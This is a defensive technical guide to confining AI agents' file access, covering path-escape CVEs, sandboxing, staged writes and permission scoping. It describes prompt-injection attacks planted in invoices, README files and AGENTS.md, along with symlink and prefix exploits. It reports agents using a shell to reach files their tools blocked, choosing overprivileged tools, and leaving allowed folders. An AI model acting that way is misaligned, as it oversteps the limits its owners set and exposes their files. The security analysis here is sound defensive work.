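Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents `safe_join`, a function that performs the first four steps and is part of a Python kit for building MCP servers. It rejects any absolute path from the model, because Python drops the first half of a join when the second half is absolute. For example, joining `/srv/docs` and `/home/ana/keys.txt` gives `/home/ana/keys.txt`. A tool can instead accept absolute paths, as long as it puts them through the remaining steps.

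In step 2, the tool should let the operating system resolve the path. Suppose `/srv/docs/old` is a link to `/backup/2024`, and the model asks for `/srv/docs/old/../plan.txt`. A program that resolves the path as text will remove `old/..` and get `/srv/docs/plan.txt`. But Linux follows the link first, so it opens `/backup/plan.txt`. Windows removes `old/..` first, according to *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), so code that is right on one system can be wrong on the other.

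The comparison in step 3 is easy to get wrong. A programmer may test only whether the path starts with `/srv/docs`. That test correctly accepts `/srv/docs/plan.txt`, but it also accepts `/srv/docs-private/salaries.txt`. Comparing whole path components fixes this, since `docs` and `docs-private` are different names.

The one exception to step 4 is when the agent creates a file. The path doesn't exist yet, so the operating system can't resolve it. Instead, the tool has to resolve the folder that will contain the file, and it should do so only when the operating system reports that nothing exists at that path.

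### The flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem server is meant to stay inside folders that the owner names at start-up, but it had flaws in both the comparison and the exception. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber describes finding the flaws on 30 March 2025 and reporting them the same day. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July.

CVE-2025-53110 was the "starts with" mistake, in which the code treated any path beginning with the same characters as the allowed folder's path as inside that folder. To exploit this, an attacker needed a way to steer the tool calls and a neighbouring file or folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name. Such names also occur in ordinary use. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, which describes an independent discovery of the same flaw, gives the example of a finance folder called `data` next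 to one called `data-archived`.

CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server did resolve a link and compare its target with the allowed folder, but the error-handling code then undid the result:

1. The server resolved the link, found that the target was outside, and raised an error to refuse the request.
2. An error handler in the same function caught the refusal. The programmer had written the handler for files that did not exist yet, but it caught every kind of error.
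3. The handler checked the folder containing the link, when the file at risk was in the folder containing the target. The link's folder was allowed, so the check passed.
4. The handler returned the original path, and the operating system followed the link when the server opened it.

The check wrongly treated every error at this point as a missing file. Fixing the prefix comparison alone would not have helped, because the link could be inside the allowed folder.

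An injected instruction could exploit the second flaw only if someone had put a link in the allowed folder, or in a neighbouring folder that the first flaw exposed. None of the server operations that Beber lists creates a link. In the demonstration, a less privileged user of the same computer made one. A link can also arrive in a downloaded project or in an archive that someone unpacks. Once the link was in place, the attacker could read and write any file that the server's account could, including start-up entries.

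During the tests, Claude looked up its list of allowed folders, noticed that it had gone outside them, and said this might be a security vulnerability. It had already accessed the outside folder, so noticing afterward would not have protected the files.

The fix came as part of a larger rewrite, according to Embrace The Red, and is included in version 2025.7.1 and later. The current server resolves each path to its real location and compares that location with the allowed folders. It does the same for every entry it finds while searching subfolders.

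Published severity scores for the link flaw range from high to critical. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives it 7.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual scoring system, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives it 9.6 under version 3.1. Beber's announcement, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), gives it 8.4. For the prefix flaw, Tenable's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 7.3 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.0. The 7.5 score reflects only an attacker's ability to read files, although Beber reported that an attacker could also change them.

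Other products had the same two flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) records that Claude Code used prefix matching until version 0.2.111. Almost a year later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) described a flaw in Cursor, which resolved a path before writing but, if resolution failed, used the unresolved path and wrote the file without asking the user. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.

### When the check is right but incomplete

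A tool can contain a sound check but not apply it everywhere. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reports such a case from September 2026 in a small open-source file server. The server refused to read a file through a link that led outside the allowed folder, but its search tool returned text from the same file. The search checked only the folder where it started, then followed any links it found inside. The programmer had assumed that everything below an approved folder was also approved. The fix is to check every entry. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, also examined several other file servers and found that Anthropic's and two more already did this.

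Rules that forbid access to particular files have to apply to the resolved path, as the folder limit does. Claude Code let users set such rules, but it could still read a denied file through a link with another name, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026).

The allowed folder must also come from someone the owner trusts. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 of Codex CLI, the sandbox could take its writable folder from a working directory the model had chosen, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore change where it was allowed to write. OpenAI's fix bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session.

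If the harness asks the user to approve a write, the prompt should show the resolved path. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes how six coding assistants followed links out of the project folder. Several asked the user to approve an edit to an ordinary project file when the write would go to a sensitive file elsewhere. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

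Wiz objects that users can't give informed consent if the prompt hides the target. That seems right, since an approval covers only what the user could read. Anthropic later said Claude Code had shown a warning about links since version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report. But Wiz's results list the newer version 2.1.42, so the two accounts conflict.

### The gap between checking and opening

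Even a correct check can approve one file while the tool opens another, because most tools look up a path twice, once to check it and once to open it. Between the two lookups, someone can replace part of the path with a link that leads the second lookup to a different file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. `safe_join` has this limit too, and Model Context Protocol describes its link check as "point-in-time".

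An attacker can use the gap only if something can change the folder at the right moment, such as another user, a second agent or a sync program. The risk is small if one agent works alone in a private folder. It is larger for the bookkeeper, whose suppliers upload files while the agent is running, but only if the sync program can deliver a link.

The Filesystem server's patch made writes harder to redirect outside the allowed folder. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110* explains that the server now creates a new file only if nothing has that name, so a planted link makes the write fail. To change an existing file, the server writes a temporary file and renames it over the old one, which replaces a link instead of following it. These measures protect the last name in the path, but someone could still swap a folder higher up for a link.

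Closing the gap completely takes help from the operating system. When a program opens a file or folder, it receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to that object even if someone later renames or replaces the path. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* sets out how to use descriptors for a safe lookup:

1. Open the allowed folder and keep its descriptor.
2. Open the next component of the path relative to that descriptor, refusing symbolic links.
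3. Repeat for each component, using the descriptor from the one before.
4. Do all reading and writing through the last descriptor.

There is no second lookup for an attacker to redirect. On Linux 5.6 and later, a program can get the same protection from one request to the operating system, called `openat2`. The program supplies a folder's descriptor, a path and some rules for following it. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* lists these among the rules:

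| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | fails if any part of the path leads out of the folder |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | treats the folder as the top of the disk, so that links and `..` cannot lead above it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | fails if the path contains any symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | fails if the path crosses into another mounted file system |

The first two rules make the request fail if someone is changing folders during the lookup and Linux can't be sure that a `..` stayed inside the allowed folder. The program may then try again. Refusing every link is simplest, but it can break legitimate set-ups that rely on links.

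The programming language also matters. Since version 1.24, Go has offered a type called `os.Root` that opens files relative to a fixed folder and refuses links that lead out of it. It does not stop bind mounts, which make one folder appear inside another. Neil explains that this is deliberate, because only an administrator can create them. Node.js, in which Anthropic wrote the Filesystem server, lacks the functions for opening a file relative to a descriptor, so a server written in it needs an add-on or an outside restriction to close the gap fully.

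*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a slower version of this problem that affects the agent as a whole, in which the agent checks a file's contents and then acts on a stale copy after the file has changed. A file descriptor doesn't prevent this, because the contents of the same file can change. The tool can compare the file with the version the agent read and refuse to write if they differ.

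### Confining the process

The owner can also have the operating system restrict the whole program that runs the file tools. The operating system then checks every attempt to open a file against its own rules, even if the tool's code has already allowed it.

Landlock, a Linux feature since version 5.13, lets a program restrict its own file access without administrator rights. The program lists the folders it needs and what it may do in each, such as reading or creating files. After it applies the list, it can add restrictions but never remove them. Any program it then starts inherits the same limits, so a command-line program called by a file tool can't open files outside those folders either. In *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) recommends granting rights to specific folders instead of a whole home directory.

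Landlock's first two versions can't stop a program from truncating a file, so a confined tool could still empty files outside its folder if its account has write permission. The example code in Landlock's documentation also continues without protection if the computer doesn't support Landlock. That may suit a program for which Landlock is optional, but a tool whose threat model relies on Landlock should not start without it.

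A container instead gives a program its own view of the file system, and the owner chooses which folders appear in it. A container with only the invoices and accounts folders would keep the bookkeeper's agent away from the login keys, but mounting the whole home directory would expose them. Salaün points out that the Linux features behind containers were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained rules. Some special links in the `/proc` folder can also refer to objects outside the container, so Linux man-pages suggests that programs refuse to follow them.

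The restriction has to cover the process that opens the files. Cursor ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, but its write tool ran with the user's full privileges. The path flaw therefore let the agent overwrite the sandbox's helper program, and later commands then ran without a sandbox. An MCP file server is easier to confine because it is a separate program that doesn't need the harness's network access or login details.

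### What each kind of limit stops

| Problem | Path check in the tool | Opening relative to a fixed folder | Confining the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading path or link | stops it if every step is correct | stops it | stops it |
| A link swapped in after the check | may miss it | stops it | stops access outside the permitted folders |
| A tool function that skips the check | no protection | no protection | stops access outside the permitted folders |
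| A command that the tool starts | no protection | no protection | applies the same folder limits |
| An allowed folder that is too wide | no protection | no protection | no protection if the same folder is permitted |
| Misuse of files inside the folder | no protection from a location check | no protection | little, beyond limits such as read-only access |

Operating-system limits protect better against programming mistakes because one set of rules covers every function in the tool. The tool's own code can also enforce rules that depend on the task, such as a ban on moving files from accounts to invoices, and return a clear explanation so the model doesn't keep retrying a forbidden path.

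Confining the agent to its two permitted folders would not by itself prevent the false payee record or the leak of the payroll file through the invoices folder, because both attacks use only paths inside those folders.

### Cases a reviewer should test

A reviewer should call the file tools without going through the model, because the model may refuse or reword a suspicious path. The test needs a spare folder with worthless files, plus a marked file outside it that no tool should be able to read, change or delete. Each test case should be tried on every tool, including search, and on both the source and destination paths of a move.

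| Case | Safe result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary file inside the folder | the tool opens it |
| A path with `..` that ends inside the folder | the tool opens the intended file, or refuses all such paths |
| A path with `..`, or an absolute path, that ends outside | refusal |
| A neighbouring folder whose name begins with the allowed folder's name | refusal |
| A link to a file outside | refusal for both reading and writing |
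| A link to a folder outside, met during a search or listing | the tool does not list or read what is in it |
| A link whose target does not exist | refusal, with no new file outside |
| A path that the tool cannot resolve, for instance because it lacks permission | refusal |
| A new file in an existing subfolder | the tool creates it inside the allowed folder |
| A forbidden file under another name, through a link | refusal |
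| A request to work from a different folder | the boundary stays where the owner set it |
| An allowed folder that is itself reached through a link | ordinary files still open, and outside files do not |
| A write that needs approval | the prompt shows the resolved path |
| On Windows, drive letters, backslashes and reserved device names | refusal if the path leads outside or to a device |

The gap between checking a path and opening it is hard to test this way, because a harmful swap may succeed only once in thousands of attempts. The reviewer should read the code to see whether the tool looks up the path again after the check. If it does, and other people or programs can change the folder while the agent works, the owner should also confine the process.

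## Choosing controls that match the capabilities granted

Folder limits can't prevent harm inside the allowed folders, such as the bookkeeper's false payee record, so the owner needs other controls. The table below matches each kind of threat with controls that act on it directly.

| Threat | Controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a secret | narrow read access; credentials kept where the agent can't reach them | the task itself may require confidential files |
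| The data reaches an outsider | closed outbound routes; fixed recipients | the owner may have missed a route, and the model's provider still receives the text |
| The agent damages a file | changes held for review; earlier versions out of the agent's reach; undo | a reviewer may accept a quiet alteration |
| A written file leads to a running command | protected paths; a separate data folder; a sandbox around the program that runs the file | the user may intend to run the code the agent wrote |

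Limiting read access is usually the easiest of these controls to apply, but many products request broad access instead. Bonnett (2026), in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access*, reports that more and more agent tools request Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens protected files across the whole disk. Apple strongly advises users not to grant it. If a task needs a password, the harness can store it and log in for the agent, so the password never appears in a file the agent can read.

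### Two mismatches

Command filters inspect each shell command before it runs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate filter that undoes simple disguises, works out which paths the command touches, compares it with known dangerous patterns and sends only doubtful cases to a language model. It wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and took about two milliseconds per command on average. It is far from a complete defence, since a version without the language model still left a harm rate of 37% when the researchers ran attack commands in a container. They recommend using the filter in addition to a sandbox.

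This filter would do nothing for the bookkeeper's agent, because it checks command strings and an agent with only file tools never produces them. The request to change a payee record reaches the harness as an operation, a path and some text. An owner who installs a command filter here may feel protected even though nothing checks the agent's writes.

The opposite mistake is to rely on a folder rule in the file tools when the agent also has a shell tool. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents used the shell to read or delete files that their file tools had blocked. This can happen without an attacker. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after someone denies a request. The owner has to remove the shell tool or have the operating system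 apply the folder limit to the shell.

### Five designs for a file assistant

Some controls change what the agent reads before it acts. In a case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare five designs for an assistant that finds and moves files such as tax documents. They reason from how each design works and don't include measured attack rates in the comparison.

The simplest design gives the model a full shell tool, which in principle lets it do any task, including ones nobody planned for. But any file the model reads could contain instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code, and even without an attacker it might delete many files by mistake. Restricting the model to particular commands, such as the search command `find`, doesn't reliably stop attackers from running code, because they can still exploit careless handling of the commands' arguments.

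If an agent must ask the user to confirm each command, it keeps all of the shell's abilities and the user has a chance to stop an attack. But the user has to read a long series of commands, many of which mean nothing to someone who isn't a computer expert. An attacker could probably also disguise a harmful command as an innocent one.

Another option is to have programmers write a fixed set of actions. The model picks the action that fits the user's request and never sees any file or result, so text in the files can't influence it. This gives the strongest protection of the five, but it removes most of the reason for using a language model. The model can't judge whether a document is about tax, for example, and the programmers have to anticipate every task.

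A more flexible design has the model commit to a list of commands before it reads anything, so an instruction in a file can't add a command. This works badly when the right command depends on what an earlier one found. The list also doesn't fix the arguments to those commands. If the model commits only to `find` and `mv`, the command that moves files, planted text could still persuade it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

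Replacing the shell with a search tool and a move tool, as in a file-only agent, would leave the same leak, because those tools do roughly what `find` and `mv` do. The bookkeeper's payroll file leaked this way when it was moved into the shared invoices folder. A rule limiting where files can be moved would have stopped it, while a shorter list of tools would have helped only if it left out the move tool.

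Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer a design that separates reading from acting. A controller model plans the task but does not read the files. For each file, it starts a separate copy of the model that has no tools and can return only a value from a fixed set, such as yes or no, or one of several categories. The controller then moves the files according to those answers. At worst, a hostile instruction in a file can cause that one file to be put in the wrong place.

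The drawback is that the task has to be split into small questions with fixed answers. "Is this an invoice?" is suitable, but renaming songs by artist and title, another of the paper's examples, is less suitable because the answer is free text that an attacker could fill with instructions. The controller also needs a way to refer to files. If it lists the folder, it reads names that the attacker may have chosen, so the harness should identify the files to it by number instead.

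The bookkeeper could use this design for most invoices. An isolated reader could return only a supplier from a fixed list and an amount, and the harness would check that the amount is a number. The reader could not pass on the planted instruction to change a bank account, because neither field can contain it. The supplier could still lie about the amount, but any supplier can do that with a false invoice.

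### Holding changes until someone reviews them

Some tasks can't be split this way, so the owner also needs a way to recover when the agent makes a harmful change. Zhong and colleagues built a file system for this purpose, YoloFS, which has three parts.

1. **Staging.** When the agent changes, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays as it was until the user commits the change. The agent can't commit its own changes.
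2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the state of the files and shows the agent what changed. The agent can return to an earlier state if something went wrong.
3. **Progressive permission.** If a command touches a path that needs a decision, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular path and operation. The user can answer once or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.

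The researchers tested the first two parts on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code style checker also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten tasks. In the eleventh, it took the program apart and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any.

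In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For instance, a deployment script deleted the source code folder, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The real files were still intact because the user had not committed the changes, but a person would have had to spot what the agent missed. The projects were also tiny, with only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a larger project, the harmful change could be one of hundreds.

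A second test measured how YoloFS affected routine work, using 112 tasks with a single file operation each. With YoloFS, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, and succeeded in 99% of tasks, compared with 98% without it. Claude Code with YoloFS still did not outperform Codex, which also needed the user 0.4 times per task and succeeded every time.

Agents ran shell commands in both experiments, so the results don't directly test the design on file tools. Staging should be simpler for a file-only agent, because the harness performs every write and can save the new version separately. Staging would also help with auto-run files. If an agent changes an editor's settings in a staged copy, an editor working on the real files won't load the change until the user commits it.

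The accounting program imports records every night, so staging would keep the false account number out of the import only if the bookkeeper reviewed the change before committing it. Showing the old and new account numbers side by side would give the bookkeeper a reason to call the supplier, whereas a summary such as "1 payee record modified" would be easy to approve.

### Why undo does not help with a leaked secret

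Undoing an agent's changes can repair a damaged file but not a leak, because whoever received the data keeps a copy. Even if no outsider has yet received a secret the agent read, restoring an earlier snapshot leaves that secret in the model's context and the provider's logs.

YoloFS therefore asks for permission before a sensitive read but lets changes go ahead and reviews them later. An owner without YoloFS can follow the same rule by staging writes and deciding in advance which reads to allow. The owner can sometimes make a stolen secret useless, for example by changing a password, but can't do this for a payroll file or a medical record.

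### Giving each agent its own permissions

CapScope limits what an agent can do after it has read hostile text. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built it for coding agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. For example, one agent might run the tests and another edit the code. If both have the same permissions, hostile text in the test output can lead the agent running the tests to edit the code.

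CapScope sets the permissions before any agent opens a file:

1. A language model receives the user's request and a list of the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit for the whole task. Nothing the agents read later can raise that limit.
3. When one agent hands work to another, the harness gives the second agent only permissions that fall within the limit, according to its role. The agent that runs the tests gets no permission to write.
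4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

The researchers compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small bug-fixing tasks. They planted an instruction to do something plausible that the repair didn't need, such as writing to another project file. They put it in one of five places, such as the README, a code comment or the test output. They ran each arrangement 75 times.

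| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The general list made almost no difference because it named familiar dangers, such as password files, while the attacks involved ordinary project work. A policy written for the task helped somewhat. Separate permissions for each agent helped most, which fits the reasoning behind the isolated readers in the file assistant. The model itself did not get much better at resisting the attacks. It still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness usually blocked it.

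All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can still influence how an agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the harness grants within the upper limit. CapScope took more than twice as long on average as running with full permissions, partly because agents kept retrying actions the harness had refused. In two of the seven failed repairs, the first step had left out a permission the repair needed.

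The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and only small Python projects. The model that predicts the permissions reads file names, and Bouras and colleagues did not test hostile ones. This is a more serious gap for a file agent. The risk may be minor in a source code project, but in a folder where suppliers upload invoices, a stranger can choose a file name before the task starts. The harness should therefore leave the names in that folder out of the first step.

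CapScope does not protect confidentiality either. An agent that may read one file and write another can copy data from the first to the second. CapScope's read rules cover only the read tool, so an agent with a shell could still read other files with commands such as `grep`. The researchers say a deployment that needs confidentiality has to restrict those commands with a sandbox.

### Removing a tool or asking the agent not to use it

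An owner who worries about a powerful tool can take it away or tell the agent to avoid it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that helps compare these options. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six simulated tools that can all complete the task, three with modest permissions and three with more than the task needs. In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database.

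The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the modest ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Many models turned to powerful tools more often after the first call to a modest tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 35 after two modest tools had failed.

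Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools. After such training, one small Qwen model refused far more harmful tasks, but its use of these tools rose from 50% to 61%. That is understandable, since changing an employee's manager is a legitimate request and only the method is excessive. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models to prefer modest tools, but most owners use a model someone else trained.

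Owners can easily change the text the model receives. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models. They tried an instruction to use the least powerful sufficient tool, a label on each tool showing how much power it had, and both together. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of scenarios in which each used a powerful tool at any point.

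| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Labels look more effective on the original benchmark's measure, which doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent tries all the modest ones first. On that measure, labels cut the rate for Qwen3.5-397B from 38% to 19%. But the model mostly tried the modest tools first and then used the same powerful one. Each modest tool would have worked on a second try, so the powerful one was still unnecessary. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it.

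Removing the powerful tools would bring every number in the table to zero. In these scenarios, the agent could in principle still do every task, because a modest tool was always enough. In real work, an agent may need a delete tool once a month, and an owner who removes it has to do that job by hand or put the tool back for one session. That extra work seems worthwhile when misuse of the tool would do serious damage. An instruction makes more sense for guiding the agent's choice among tools whose misuse the owner could tolerate.

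Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may do better. The low numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also need some care, because in most scenarios it tried each modest tool once, stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 20% of the tasks without help. That is a safe way to fail, but an owner under pressure to finish the work might respond by granting more access.

Which permission to remove is not always obvious. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had no single smallest permission that was sufficient, compared with about 3% for Google. For example, a program can read the details of a project in BigQuery, a Google data service, with either a permission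 that covers 286 operations and includes writing or a read-only permission that covers 565.

A file agent's owner can face a similar choice. To look up an old invoice, the agent could use a tool that reads every folder or one that reads and writes a single folder. Each tool grants access that the other lacks, so the owner can't choose by "least privilege" alone but can use the threat model to decide. If a leak would be worse than a damaged file, the owner should choose the single-folder tool and stage its writes.

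### Approval fatigue

Several of these controls require a person to approve something, and people tire of this quickly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of prompts, compared with 93% in the company's account of its sandboxes.

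A test from August 2026 gives more direct evidence of how many harmful actions get through. According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or about 14%. The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over time. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used these results to justify making automated review the default for most customers.

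People did much better in Alex Wauters's browser game, where players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 40,000 plays, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats, and 7% approved everything (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Wauters points out that players knew they were being tested and that about a third of the commands were threats. At work, where threats are rare, people have much less reason to stay alert.

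Even careful users get tired of reviewing an agent's actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Many users stop answering prompts altogether. Automatic approval was part of the cause in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 misuse reports.

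The wording of the prompts is part of the problem. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file and had to approve a multi-line shell script. A prompt for a file tool can show the path and the exact change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products mostly show such previews for file edits, while prompts for commands tend to show a single line of raw text. These previews are an advantage of file tools, provided the harness shows the resolved path.

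It also helps to ask users for approval less often and about more important decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users who approve 97% of single prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The gap suggests that people are attentive when they have something substantial to judge, though plans may also need more correction than commands do. A file agent could ask for approval only for sensitive reads and for one review of all changes at the end, as YoloFS does.

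Automated review leaves people with less to check, but a model that reads untrusted text can misjudge it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets through about one in nine, and an attacker can keep trying. An owner should treat both human and automated approval as a way to catch some mistakes, and also set firm limits that hold even when an action is approved.

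### File tools or a shell in a sandbox

People who agree that agents need firm limits disagree about where to put them. Some would give the agent only restricted file tools, while others would give it a shell and run everything in a strong sandbox.

The best argument for file tools is that an owner can know in advance what the agent can do. The owner can check six or seven operations on two folders by hand. The harness can also enforce rules specific to the task. It logs the operation and path for each call, so an investigator can see which files the agent read and changed. With a shell, the log may contain only a command such as `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't show what the script did.

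The small set of actions that file tools allow also limits accidents. An agent with a shell can wipe a drive with one badly quoted command, as happened in one of Zhong and colleagues' reports. File tools can still destroy files, but they work on the files they are given, and the harness can cap how many they delete.

The best argument for the sandboxed shell is that agents do much of their work by running programs, such as tests, converters and data analysis, and no fixed list of file operations covers that. An owner who offers only file tools will keep getting requests for exceptions, and each new tool adds code and bugs. A sandbox puts all the tools inside one boundary enforced by the operating system, so a mistake in one tool's path check doesn't expose the rest of the disk.

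In *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, software developer Holloran (2026) argues that approval prompts and lists of allowed commands won't contain a coding agent, but that isolating its files and network will, as long as the owner also keeps secrets out of the sandbox. A good sandbox also reduces approval fatigue, since the harness can let the agent work inside it without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

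In practice, many sandboxes do not suit the work, a problem Zhong and colleagues found in 41 reports. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and the harness then offered to run the command without protection. After repeated offers, some users switched the sandbox off. Other users had a working sandbox and still lost files inside it. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

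The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a sandbox determines how far harm can spread, while file tools determine what the agent can do to the files it legitimately reaches. The bookkeeper's greatest risk is a wrong number in the accounts folder, and any sandbox must include that folder for the agent to do its job. The task doesn't need a shell, which would add ways to cause that harm, so file tools are the better choice here. They can also run inside a sandbox in case a path check fails.

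For a coding assistant, there is a stronger case for sandboxing the shell than for removing it. Code execution is part of the threat model even without a shell tool, and an assistant that can't run tests is much less useful. The owner gets more from a sandbox that contains the project, holds no credentials and allows little or no network access.

YoloFS gives a shell agent some of the auditability of file tools. It shows which files each command changed, regardless of how the command was written. Its record of reads is less complete, because it includes reads that were blocked or triggered a permission prompt but omits those that a rule already allowed. An owner who needs to know every file an agent has opened, for instance after a suspected leak, would still learn more from a file tool's log.

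## A worked threat model and how to test it

Suppose the bookkeeper sets up a simpler agent that only sorts incoming invoices. Suppliers upload them through a web form, which saves them in one folder on the bookkeeper's computer. The agent reads each invoice and identifies its supplier and month. The harness runs on the same computer, the model runs on a provider's servers, and only the bookkeeper sees the agent's replies.

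The adversary is a dishonest supplier who wants to see a rival's prices or divert a rival's payments. The supplier has no login, but it chooses the names and contents of the files it uploads and can try again with every new invoice.

### The invoice assistant under three grants

The first version of the assistant has read-only access, so it can only tell the bookkeeper where each invoice belongs. The second has read and write access to the invoices folder, so it can file the invoices itself. The third has a shell tool that runs under the bookkeeper's account.

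| | Read-only | Read and write in one folder | Full shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | suppliers' prices and bank details | the same, plus complete and correct invoices | everything the bookkeeper's account can open, including payroll and login keys |
| Adversary | a dishonest supplier | a dishonest supplier | a dishonest supplier, and anyone whose web page or software the agent fetches |
| Possible leaks | the provider receives each invoice; a reply with an image address could send a rival's prices to the supplier | the same | any file the account can open could go straight to the attacker's server |
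| Possible damage | wrong advice, but no changed files | misfiled, altered or deleted invoices | any file the account can change |
| Routes to execution | none, if the read tool starts no other program | none, if it is also true that no program runs or obeys files in the folder | direct |
| Controls | plain-text replies; nothing but invoices in the folder | the same, plus original copies out of the agent's reach and a review of changes | a sandbox with only this folder and no network access |
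| Remaining risk | the provider's copy; advice the bookkeeper doesn't check | a wrong change that the reviewer accepts | the risks of the middle column, plus any flaw in the sandbox |

The model's own mistakes can cause the same kinds of damage without an adversary.

Sorting doesn't require a shell or any change to an invoice's contents. The bookkeeper can therefore narrow the middle grant to a move tool that cannot overwrite existing files and a write tool that can change only an index of suppliers, amounts and due dates. A hostile invoice could then cause a misfiled document or a wrong line in the index, but it could not change the bank number on a rival's invoice.

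### Adding a synced folder or a script

Suppose the bookkeeper now uses a sync program to share each supplier's subfolder with that supplier, so that suppliers can check which invoices have arrived. A misfiled invoice, previously just a nuisance, would now show a supplier a rival's prices, whether the misfiling was deliberate or a mistake.

The leaks entry for the read-only assistant stays the same because the assistant can't move anything, although the bookkeeper could still follow its wrong advice. The shell's entry changes even with the sandbox, because the sync program runs outside it and has network access. The web form records which supplier uploaded each file, and the harness can use that record to block a move into any other supplier's subfolder, regardless of the model's output.

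Next, suppose the bookkeeper adds a script that reads the index each night and prepares a list of payments. If the script treats the index only as data, an attacker gains no new way to run commands, but a wrong line in the index could now lead to a wrong payment. The script could compare each amount with the purchase order and hold any payment that doesn't match.

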